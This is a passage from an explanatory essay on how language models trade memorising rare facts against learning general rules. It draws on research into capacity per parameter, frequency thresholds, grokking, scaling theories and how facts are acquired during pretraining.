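| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 2 after 1,000 exposures, 1 after 100 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples, all correct | 2.04 to 2.19 for larger sets |
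| Guo and Li | Which strings belong to a chosen set | about 2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Binary strings of unequal frequency | 0.5 to 1 |

The number of exposures a model needs can also change during training. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all their strings partway through training, the models learned the new set much faster than the first. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after seeing them once. Because the strings were random, the improvement came from better memorisation, not from a better grasp of language. Large models may therefore pick up rarer facts than the biography experiments suggest. However, learning the new strings made the models forget the old ones.

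### When there are more facts than room

Training a model on too many facts may reduce the number it can recall. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when the facts in the training data exceed a model's capacity, the model gets fewer right than its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse if some facts are much more common than others, as they are in real text.

A model can memorise more facts if some are dropped from its training data, chosen using the model's own loss, and the rest appear at more even frequencies. Trained this way on Wikipedia, a 110-million-parameter model memorised 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training. It matched a model more than ten times its size that had trained on the full dataset.

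For example, suppose a model has room for 1,000 bits, and each fact is a choice among 1,024 options, which takes 10 bits to store. If the training data contains 100 facts, the model can store them all. If it contains 200, the model may store 5 bits about each, enough to narrow 1,024 options down to 32. It would then get only about six of the 200 right. Storing 100 facts completely and ignoring the rest would lower the total loss by the same 1,000 bits, so minimising the loss does not favour that option. Morris and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real text. With larger training sets, models memorised about the same amount in total, but less of each passage.

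Allen-Zhu and Li found that junk text in the training data can also greatly reduce how many useful facts a model stores. When junk made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. Adding a marker to the start of every useful passage, like a site's name on a web page, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold.

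### Eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If their capacity figure holds at that size, the arithmetic is simple:

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits ≈ 29 billion bits

29 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

The model has one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens of training text. If the text has an entropy of 2 bits per token, even a perfect model of the language would need another 30 trillion bits to store the corpus word for word, about a thousand times this model's capacity. Storing even a thousandth of the corpus would leave no capacity for learning English. The measurements in the table differ by a factor of eight at most, so the whole corpus would be far too large to store under any of them.

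But 0.002 bits is an average, and models can store far more about some passages than others. Nguyen and colleagues note that commercial models can recite much of the first Harry Potter book. The book is roughly 100,000 tokens long, so at 2 bits per token it would take up 200,000 bits, less than 0.001 per cent of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Storing facts can be an even more efficient use of capacity, because a stored fact lowers the loss every time it appears. At 2 bits per parameter, the same model could hold 16 billion bits of facts. If each stored bit reduced the loss by one bit in 1,000 places, the total reduction would be 16 trillion bits, or about 1 bit per token in the corpus. If each fact appeared only 100 times and the model stored 1 bit per parameter, the reduction would be about 0.05 bits per token.

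Both estimates are generous. They assume that the whole model is filled with facts and that the surrounding text never gives the answer away, and the experiments with junk data suggest that a model would retain far fewer of the rarer facts. Still, a model that can't store its corpus could lower its loss a lot by storing facts, as Ruthenis supposes.

Researchers disagree about whether a model would have room for all the facts there are to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a model with 7 billion parameters. By contrast, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Basareh and colleagues object that the models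 in Lu's study were still learning more facts with further passes, so a smaller model might be enough.

Small models do run out of capacity when trained on ordinary text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter. When they trained it further on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter had enough spare capacity to improve at Spanish without losing any English. The 8-billion-parameter model had about 1,900 tokens per parameter, between the two. As a model gets closer to its capacity, learning a new fact or rule increasingly means losing something it has already learned.

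## When is a rule cheaper than a list of facts?

If a fact or rule applies to a fraction f of all tokens and saves b bits wherever it applies, learning it lowers the loss by f × b bits per token. Storing it takes c bits of the model's capacity. Once the model is full, storing a new item means displacing something else, so loss is lowest when the model holds the items with the highest f × b / c.

Suppose a minor composer's birth year comes up once in a billion tokens, and knowing it saves 10 bits. Storing it lowers the loss by 10⁻⁸ bits per token. A rule that saves only one bit but applies once in 100,000 tokens lowers the loss by 10⁻⁵ bits per token, as much as a thousand such birth years. Storing a thousand birth years takes at least 10,000 bits, or 5,000 parameters at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. A model with no spare capacity should therefore store the rule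 if it fits into fewer than 5,000 parameters, but the birth years if the rule needs 50,000.

The answer changes quickly with the rule's frequency.

| The rule saves one bit once in | Birth years it is worth | It wins if it needs fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 500,000 parameters |
| 100,000 tokens | 1,000 | 5,000 parameters |
| 10 million tokens | 10 | 50 parameters |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.1 | half a parameter |

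Subject-verb agreement belongs somewhere near the top of this table, and a trick for solving one family of integrals near the bottom. But the composer isn't very obscure, since something mentioned once in a billion tokens appears 15,000 times in a corpus of 15 trillion. If we compared rules with facts that appear only 150 times, every allowance in the last column would be a hundred times larger. The right comparison is with the least useful facts the model would otherwise hold, and those depend on the model's size.

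### Facts that a model has room for and doesn't learn

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) derive this trade-off from information theory and test it in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into ordinary web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters on the mixture. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, the model could complete almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. It began to learn them when they made up more than 30 per cent.

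Lack of room does not explain the failure. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, the biographies held roughly 15 million bits, about a tenth of what a model of this size can store. The explanation that Gu and colleagues give is that every bit of capacity lowered the total loss more when it went to the web text. They assume that the loss on web text falls as a power law in capacity M:

web loss = entropy + A × M^−α

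One more bit of capacity then saves A × α × M^−(α+1), which shrinks as the model grows. A bit spent on a biography always saves the same amount, namely the frequency of the fact. So a small model should ignore the biographies, and a model past a certain size should suddenly start to learn them. Rearranged, the formula gives the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

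The exponent predicted from the loss curve on web text was 1.28, and the experiments gave 1.15. At 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts 14 times rarer. The threshold also generally fell with model size in three families of openly available models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2), though for these Gu and colleagues had to use Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency.

The experiment doesn't reveal whether rules or other facts kept the model from memorising the biographies, because the web text contained grammar, common facts and much else. It does suggest that rare rules are as likely to go unlearned as rare facts. The group also took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. With coordinates from 0 to 99, there are 99 million such problems, far too many for a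 small model to memorise. Accuracy stayed low until the examples were common enough or the model was large enough, then jumped.

### The price of addition

For addition, we can easily work out how much storage the rule and the list of facts each need. There are 900 three-digit numbers, from 100 to 999, so there are 810,000 ordered pairs to add. Each answer carries about 10.5 bits, allowing for some totals being more common than others. A table of all the answers needs 8.5 million bits, or 2.4 million parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured.

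| Digits in each number | Pairs | Bits in the table | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,100 | 58,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 810,000 | 8.5 million | 2.4 million |
| 4 | 81 million | 1.1 billion | 310 million |
| 6 | 810 billion | 17 trillion | 4.6 trillion |

A model that ignores the order of the two numbers needs to store only half as much, but this reduction hardly matters because each extra digit makes the table more than a hundred times larger.

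The addition method children learn at school works one column at a time. It requires the answer for each pair of digits, with and without a carried 1. These 200 answers take fewer than 900 bits to store. The method also requires some way to line up the digits and pass the carry along. Adding longer numbers reuses the same 200 answers, so the rule barely grows.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer, the type of network used in most language models, that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The smallest trained entry has 62 parameters, and the smallest with parameters set by hand has 10. A table of the same sums would take nearly 10²¹ parameters. The contestants tailored the network's design and the format of the sums to the task, and the parameter counts don't include that tailoring. Two early attempts by coding agents,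 with 1,644 and 6,080 parameters, may be a better guide to what a less specialised network needs. A language model must also recognise sums however people write them. Even so, 6,080 parameters is fewer than the two-digit table would take.

So a rule for addition easily beats a table of sums, but that doesn't mean a model should learn to add. Suppose three-digit sums turn up once in 10 million tokens. An addition rule saves 10.5 bits each time, so overall it saves as much as about 105 facts like the composer's birth year. Storing those facts takes only about 525 parameters. On these figures, a model with no spare capacity would do better to store the birth years and get the sums wrong. If the rule also handles longer numbers, prices and dates, it applies more often and may be worth learning.

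The commenter who argued with Ruthenis used the example of addition, which compares a rule only with a table of the sums it can produce. But Ruthenis's claim was about facts in general, so the rule has to be compared with birth years, place names and everything else a model could store.

### Why overfitting earns so little in one pass

When a model makes a single pass through its training corpus, what it stores from a text lowers the loss later only if the same or similar material appears again.

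A model that already predicts English perfectly would need another 2,000 bits to store the exact wording of a 1,000-token news article with an entropy of 2 bits per token. If the article never appears again in the training data, storing it saves nothing. If fifty newspapers print the same agency report, storing it saves 2,000 bits on each of the 49 later copies. Storing the wording of a popular software licence may save many thousands of times the bits it takes up. More often, only part of a text recurs, such as a name, a quotation or the date of a battle, and only that part is worth storing.

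Memorising passages saves more when developers train on the same corpus repeatedly. If they train on it four times, every passage comes back three times, so each stored bit saves three. That is far less than the saving from a fact that appears a thousand times, but a model with spare room still benefits from storing the passages, and the result is overfitting. The saving is much larger when developers make a hundred passes over a small corpus. Most web text gets few repeats, but developers often repeat or rephrase small sources that are rich in facts. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the tokens in the training data of OLMo 2, a recent model family, so its rarer facts need this repetition or rephrasing for a model to learn them.

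Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, describe the limit of useful storage by treating a model as part of a compressed file:

size of the file ≤ bits to describe the model + bits to encode the text using the model

The second quantity is the model's total loss on the text. At first, each bit added to the model reduces this loss by many bits, because it captures something that recurs. Once the model holds every regularity in the text, further bits can only record accidents, such as which of several equivalent wordings a writer chose, and each reduces the loss by at most one bit. Recording these accidents can lower training loss but not held-out loss.

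A gradient step makes the text in the current batch more probable, including its accidental details, without calculating whether any of it will appear again. Because fresh text is a fair sample of the text to come, these steps still lower held-out loss on average. Thousands of batches push the parameters the same way on grammar, so those changes add up, whereas the push towards one article's wording comes once and later steps may overwrite it. But the loss doesn't penalise storage itself, so a model with spare capacity can keep traces of a passage for a long time even if they are never useful.

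### When something seen once is worth storing

A learner can't know in advance what will return. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that this uncertainty can make memorising necessary. His setting is simpler than language. There is a large collection of different items, each with a label, and nobody knows how common any particular item is. The learner sees n random examples and then has to label new ones. Many items turn up exactly once among the examples. Feldman showed that every one of these that the learner fails to fit has a price:

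expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off items the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of an item, given that it appeared exactly once in n examples. Some of these items are so rare that they will almost never appear again. Others have a frequency of around 1/n and will appear about once in the next n examples. A learner can't tell the two kinds apart after seeing each item once, so if it ignores the very rare items, it also loses the others.

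The benefit of fitting one-off examples depends on the distribution. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 items and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on, roughly like words in English. About 17 per cent of the examples are then one-offs, and τ is 0.47 divided by 50,000. A learner that fits everything else but guesses among ten labels on the one-offs gets nine-tenths of them wrong. This adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The best possible error is about 15 per cent. The result holds even if some labels are mistaken, as long as the label in the data is still the most likely to be right. But Feldman proved that fitting the one-offs gains next to nothing if every item is either common or so rare that it will almost never appear again.

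Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, extended the argument from labels to whole examples, including in a simplified version of next-token prediction. In their tasks, any model with near-optimal accuracy has to retain nearly all the information in many of its one-off examples, even though most of it is irrelevant. For example, a model that has seen only one parking ticket from a town can't tell whether the first four digits of the reference number are the same on every ticket or random, so it has to keep all four. With twenty tickets, it could tell. They also found that in some of these tasks a model can be exponentially smaller when data is plentiful, so memorising can be a step towards a compact description.

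They assume that what a model learns about one group of examples does not help it with another, and call this a significant simplification for language. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* considers it unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

The best test so far used photographs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70 per cent of ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. For each picture, they compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. For 32 per cent of the pictures, training on the picture raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these pictures from the training set lowered accuracy on new pictures by 3.4 points, modestly more than the 2.6 points lost by removing the same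 number at random. More strikingly, for 1,298 of the 50,000 test pictures, the network's success depended noticeably on one memorised training picture, which usually looked like the test picture.

Feldman's theorem applies where the answer can't be inferred from the rest of the data, as with atomic facts, so it doesn't justify memorising a table of sums when a model could learn to add. It also sets no limit on how much the learner can store. In a dataset of n = 15 trillion tokens, a fact with a frequency of 1/n that saves 10 bits lowers the loss 15,000 times less than the composer's birth year does, and a full model would have no room for it. The theorem shows why rare facts are useful to store, but the number a model can store depends on its capacity.

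### Skills as a queue

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn a ranking by usefulness into a theory of how loss falls with scale. They suppose that what a model learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. One quantum might retrieve a fact and another might carry out an algorithm. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it should learn the most frequently used ones first. The last assumption is that the frequency of use falls off as a power law, so that the k-th quantum in the queue applies to a fraction of tokens

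p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If every quantum saves the same number of bits when it applies, the excess loss of a model that has learned the first n comes from all the ones it hasn't reached:

excess loss ∝ p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + … ∝ n^−α

If every quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the excess falls as a power law in size with exponent α. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, rarer quanta need more text, so n grows only as the amount of text to the power 1/(α+1). The excess then falls as a power law in the amount of text, with exponent α/(α+1). When α is 0.4, a model ten times larger has 40 per cent of the original excess, while training on ten times as much text leaves 52 per cent.

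Michaud and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. They made 500 small puzzles, with frequencies that followed a power law. Solving each one meant working out whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As networks grew or trained on more data, they learned the puzzles abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent. The average loss still fell smoothly, so a smooth curve can hide many sudden gains. The experiment doesn't show whether language has the same structure, because the researchers built that structure into the puzzles.

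In the Pythia language models, the loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the frequencies of the quanta should fall with a slope of −1.083. To estimate the real slope, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways during training. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

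The agreement is weaker than it looks. An exponent of 0.083 is close to what early studies found, but Yizhou Liu points out in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that those studies assumed loss could fall to zero. A later analysis that allowed for the entropy of text found an exponent of 0.34, which would predict a slope of −1.34. The measured slope of −1.24 fits either prediction.

Michaud and colleagues regard their riskiest assumption as the claim that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, or quanta. Loss on most tokens fell at several different model sizes, so most tokens would have to depend on several quanta. Some skills also build on others, which a simple queue of quanta doesn't account for. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

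Liu doubts that the power law has anything to do with the frequency of skills. In his account, one part of the loss comes from squeezing many features into a network of limited width, and another from layers that mostly average out each other's errors. A third comes from converting scores into probabilities, which slows learning as predictions grow confident. He predicts exponents of 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for training time. Fits to published results gave 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for the amount of data, which stands in for training time. If he is right, loss would fall along much the same curve whether a model was learning facts or rules, so the curve would not be evidence for either.

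### Which facts and which rules

Even if the quanta theory is correct, it doesn't favour breadth or depth, because facts and algorithms both count as quanta. It ranks quanta by frequency alone only because it assumes they all have the same size and saving. If these vary, the ranking again depends on f × b / c, where f is frequency, b is the bits saved per appearance and c is the bits stored. For a fact, b and c are roughly equal, so each stored bit saves about one bit per appearance. For a rule, c may be thousands of times larger than b.

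The table below applies this to a trillion tokens of text. The numbers are invented, apart from those carried over from the examples above.

| Item | Uses | Bits saved per use | Bits of storage | Bits saved per bit stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous date | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" to fit a name | 1 billion | 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| The minor composer's birth year | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
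| Adding three-digit numbers | 100,000 | 10.5 | 20,000 | about 50 |
| A town councillor's birth year | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A specialised technique of proof | 1,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| The wording of an article that never returns | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

Suppose a model has room for everything that saves at least 30 bits per bit stored. It learns the rules that apply everywhere, the better-known facts and, barely, how to add. It doesn't learn the proof technique, even though that comes up as often as the composer does. If the threshold behaves as Gu and colleagues measured, it could fall to about 2 for a model ten times larger. That model would also learn about the councillor, but still not the proof technique. Over this range, a bigger model learns about more people but reasons no better, as Ruthenis would expect.

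Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. They divide text into grammar, which has a fixed size, and facts, which are unlimited in number and mostly rare. In their model, the excess loss from grammar shrinks faster with more data than the excess loss from facts, so most of the later improvement comes from learning increasingly rare facts. When they trained models of different sizes on biographies that appeared with unequal frequency, the small models learned only the most common biographies, while the larger ones also learned rarer ones. But the theory doesn't include rare procedures. If real text also contains an unlimited number of those, some of the later improvement would come from learning them.

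The number of bits needed to store a rare procedure also depends on what the model has already learned. A proof technique might take 100,000 bits to store from scratch, but only 5,000 if the model can already do algebra and follow an argument by cases. It would then save 4 bits per bit stored, enough for the larger model to learn it. Rare facts benefit much less from earlier learning, since knowing one councillor's birth year doesn't help the model store another's. Adding advanced mathematics to the corpus, as Millidge suggests, would also increase the savings from the technique, but not from the councillor's birth year.

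## Which does gradient descent learn first?

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss one batch at a time, so what a model learns first depends on how strongly the examples push its parameters towards each fact or rule, and on whether they push in the same direction. It doesn't calculate savings per stored bit, even though these determine which mixture of facts and rules would give a full model the lowest loss.

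### Why shared patterns usually come first

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 sentences, and each pushes the parameters by one unit. If all the sentences follow the same grammatical rule, together they push the parameters 1,000 units towards it. If each states a different fact, the pushes point in unrelated directions, so together they move the parameters only about 32 units (√1,000), and about one unit towards each fact. The next batch pushes towards the rule again but probably doesn't mention the same facts.

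In his essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen argues that networks learn general solutions sooner because those solutions work for many examples. They therefore get "more frequent and more consistent gradient updates" than a solution that works for a single example.

Lampinen had earlier helped to prove a version of this for linear networks with several layers. What such a network has to learn splits into independent patterns, each with a strength that reflects how much of the variation in the training data it explains. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, start from the equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), which describe long plateaus followed by rapid improvement. Each pattern stays near its small starting value for a while, then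 rises steeply at about time

t = (τ / 2s) × ln(s/ε − 1)

Here s is the pattern's strength, ε is its starting value and τ sets the pace of training. Gradient descent learns a pattern twice as strong in roughly half the time.

The formula explains why networks take longer to fit random labels than real ones. Suppose a rule produces one pattern of strength 10. If we replace the labels with random ones that vary just as much, the variation spreads over many patterns, say 100. The squared strengths still sum to 100, so each pattern has a strength of 1. With a starting value of 0.01, the network learns the rule at 0.35τ and the random patterns at 2.3τ, more than six times later. A network that keeps training eventually fits the noise in its data too, and from then on its training error falls while its test error rises.

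*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) applied similar mathematics to networks with several routes from input to output. For example, ten kinds of input and ten kinds of output make 100 possible tasks. The network could use separate parameters for each task or the same parameters for all of them, and either arrangement can fit the training data perfectly. But all 100 tasks update the shared parameters, while only one task updates each separate set. The shared route therefore learns faster and removes most of the error before the separate routes have learned much. The network can then handle combinations of input and output that it never trained on.

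The shared route reliably learned faster than the separate ones only once training covered about 40 per cent of the combinations. When training covered few of them, the separate routes learned as fast and the network failed on the combinations left out of training. The initial weights also had to be small. Networks with large ones fitted the training data equally well but didn't generalise. Saxe and colleagues found the same on sets of images with up to 10,000 tasks, but they chose by hand which route was open for each task, whereas a language model has to learn this.

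This argument favours whatever many examples support, whether it is a rule or a fact. A million sentences that imply Paris is the capital of France all push the model in the same direction, just as a million plural verbs do, while a rare proof technique gets as few pushes as an obscure birth year. The argument also assumes that a small step towards a rule improves prediction. If a rule is of little use until most of its parts are in place, the early pushes towards it may be weak, however many examples it fits.

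### Grokking

Some networks memorise their examples first and learn the rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in *Grokking* (2022) using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, the number after 96 is 0, and 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the 9,312 possible divisions and tested it on the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11.

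The network got nearly all the training half right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-out half was still at chance. It showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and was nearly perfect on the held-out half only at about step 1 million. At the group's usual batch size of 512, that is about 110 passes through the training examples to memorise them and 110,000 to learn to divide. Between memorising and generalising, the loss on the held-out half rose, as it does in ordinary overfitting.

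The network had more than enough capacity to memorise the training answers, which hold about 31,000 bits. Its 400,000 parameters could store ten times that even at 0.78 bits each, the low figure measured for random labels. Once the network has stored the answers, its training loss is close to zero, so further training on the same examples hardly moves it towards any other solution.

Weight decay can supply some of the missing pressure. It shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so parameters stay large only if the examples keep pushing them up. Power and colleagues found that networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as many examples as with most of the other changes they tried. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* summarises an explanation by Varma and colleagues, who suggest that a rule can produce the right answers with smaller parameters than a memorised table can,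 so weight decay gradually favours the rule. But networks can generalise without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' best-known run, where they switched it off to emphasise how late generalisation can come.

The amount of data matters even more. In a related task, Power and colleagues trained networks on 25 to 30 per cent of the possible examples. Each percentage point removed lengthened the time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent, so a network with 25 per cent of the examples took five to eight times as long as one with 30 per cent. The time to memorise hardly changed. With much more data, networks improved on training and held-out examples almost together. For a few complicated formulas, networks did not generalise within the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the examples.

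Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only when their size falls in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its examples straight away and generalise only after the weights have shrunk. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. The delay seems to depend on how researchers set up the training as well as on the task.

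### When the rule wins from the start

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye analyse grokking by comparing the time a model needs to memorise with the time it needs to generalise. They trained two-layer transformers with widths from 10 to 1,000 on modular division. To measure memorisation time separately, they trained the same models on random answers with an equal number of bits.

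They found three outcomes. The smallest models learned neither the training answers nor the rule, somewhat larger ones learned the rule without delay, and the largest memorised first and generalised later. For the prime 113, storing the training answers would take about 55,000 parameters by their measure of capacity. The smallest models that solved the task had slightly fewer, so they had found a more compact solution than storing the answers. Some models with more than enough capacity to store the answers still generalised at once, so a model that can memorise won't necessarily do so first.

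Memorisation time depended mainly on how much of the model's capacity the answers would fill. If f is that fraction, their fit for random answers was

passes needed to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11f)

A model that needs a tenth of its capacity to memorise the answers does so in about 37 passes, while one that needs half takes about 3,100. Larger models also learned the rule sooner, but the time to memorise fell more steeply with size, so in large enough models memorising was faster than learning the rule. Song and Ye predicted that consistent grokking would begin at this crossover. Across ten primes, the predicted starting sizes were in almost the same order as the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began in models about 32 per cent smaller than predicted.

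Larger primes provide more examples, which take longer to memorise. Song and Ye extended their formulas to predict that no size of model would grok consistently for primes above about 168. None of the sizes they tried grokked consistently at 193, 197 or 199, but they found five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. The formulas also must be recalibrated for each kind of training, and the time to generalise comes from runs in which the model may also have been memorising.

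If memorisation and rule learning compete in the same way during pretraining, the model should usually learn common rules first, because a large corpus holds far more information than a model can store. The result may differ for a narrow family of problems that keeps recurring in a few forms, because a big model could memorise those answers using very little of its capacity.

### A grammar and its sentences

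Researchers can measure grammar and memory separately, in bits, by using an invented language. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) used one with 60 tokens, in six categories of ten, in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. A valid string has one token from each of five categories in a fixed order, plus one from the sixth category at either end. There are 2 million valid strings, and the training set contained 1 million of them.

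| What a model knows | Bits per training string | Bits per unseen valid string |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| The grammar | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| The grammar and exactly which strings were in training | 19.9 | unlimited |

Wang and colleagues give the first two rows, and the third follows from the number of training strings. As with Morris and colleagues' random strings, an average below 20.9 bits on the training strings is a sign of memorisation.

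All three transformers at first improved on familiar and unseen strings together. After 5,000 steps, less than one pass through the training set, they predicted familiar strings hardly any better than unseen ones. As training continued to 128 passes, the smallest model stayed close to 20.9 bits on both kinds of string. The largest had learned the grammar first but then damaged what it had learned by memorising, becoming better than 20.9 bits on familiar strings and much worse on unseen ones.

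The table helps explain the order. Learning the grammar saves 14.5 bits per string, and memorising the training set perfectly saves only one more bit. In modular division, memorising the training answers lowers training loss exactly as much as learning the rule does. The models also had no weight decay to discourage memorising later on.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained transformers, which represent tokens as vectors of numbers, on a different invented language. They tested the models on artificial vectors that lay between those of real tokens and never appeared in training. Within a few hundred steps, the largest model responded sensibly to these vectors, predicting one category of next token near one group of tokens and a different category near another. After hundreds of passes through the data, it could no longer do this, even at the centre of each group.

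Wang and colleagues offer their results as an alternative to Morris and colleagues' account, in which models generalise once memorisation has filled their capacity. The two may conflict less than they appear to, because only Wang and colleagues plot how individual models change during training.

### Learning to look up facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that a model has to learn something general before it can start memorising atomic facts, even though those facts follow no rule. They trained a model with 44 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on invented biographies adapted from Allen-Zhu and Li's, then tested it on facts about each person in wordings it hadn't seen for that person.

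The model went through three phases. It quickly learned how common each birthplace, employer and other detail was across the whole population. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time at the level a model can reach using only those frequencies. It began to connect particular people with their details only after this plateau. According to the group's fitted curve, the plateau ended after about 750 steps with 10,000 people and about 4,800 with 100,000.

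During the plateau, the model was developing the connections it would use for recall. Attention in transformers controls how much information each position takes from earlier tokens. To recall someone's employer, the model has to use the person's name, which may be several sentences back. Until attention picks out the name, the error in predicting the employer spreads over irrelevant words, and the model learns little about that person.

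Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model from scratch with attention patterns copied from an older one. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the older model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, because they focused on the type of detail to be predicted and gave too little weight to the name.

A model therefore needs a shared procedure for looking facts up before it can store them efficiently. The procedure is general, since it works for every person in the data, but it retrieves facts without inference. It also produces answers for people the model has never encountered, so the model began to give confident, wrong details about unknown people as soon as it began to recall facts about known ones.

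The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, because the model could develop the recall procedure on the familiar names. Too much imbalance caused overfitting, and the model took longer to learn rare people afterwards. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked best. Lampinen, who also worked on this study, cites such "celebrities" as a case where early memorisation helps a model learn a mechanism it later applies more widely.

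An earlier experiment tracked new facts during the pretraining of much larger models. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an openly available language model. They added 120 passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars, to the training data. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in the same words or paraphrased.

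The probability the model assigned to a fact jumped each time the fact appeared, then fell as training moved on to other text. If the fact appeared again soon enough, the new gain could add to what remained of the last one. Chang and colleagues infer that if the interval is too long, the model loses the whole gain before the next mention and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. Forgetting would then be a second obstacle to learning rare facts, in addition to the competition for capacity that Gu and colleagues found can exclude them.

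Repeating a passage word for word produced larger immediate gains than paraphrasing it, but the model forgot the repeated passages faster, and the two had similar effects by the end of the measurements. Questions that required combining several sentences from a passage improved the least after each appearance, but their gains faded more slowly. Larger batches also slowed forgetting.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each mention than the smaller one. But a model that had already read 1.5 trillion tokens learned new facts no more readily than one that had read 170 billion. In Zucchet and colleagues' small model, facts about new people became easier to learn as training went on. The results may differ because OLMo had developed its recall procedure before Chang and colleagues took their first measurement.

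### Does grokking happen in pretraining?

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report that grokking, where generalisation comes well after memorisation, does occur in pretraining, but at different times for different material. They examined ten saved checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on most of its corpus only about once. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

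Test scores began to rise steadily only after the model had "memorised" many passages in the same field, and it took more passages in mathematics and code than in the other subjects. The group then matched sets of training passages with similar test questions. In the mathematical sets they show, performance on the questions rose sharply after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for harder material. They found no single moment when the whole model switched from memorising to generalising.

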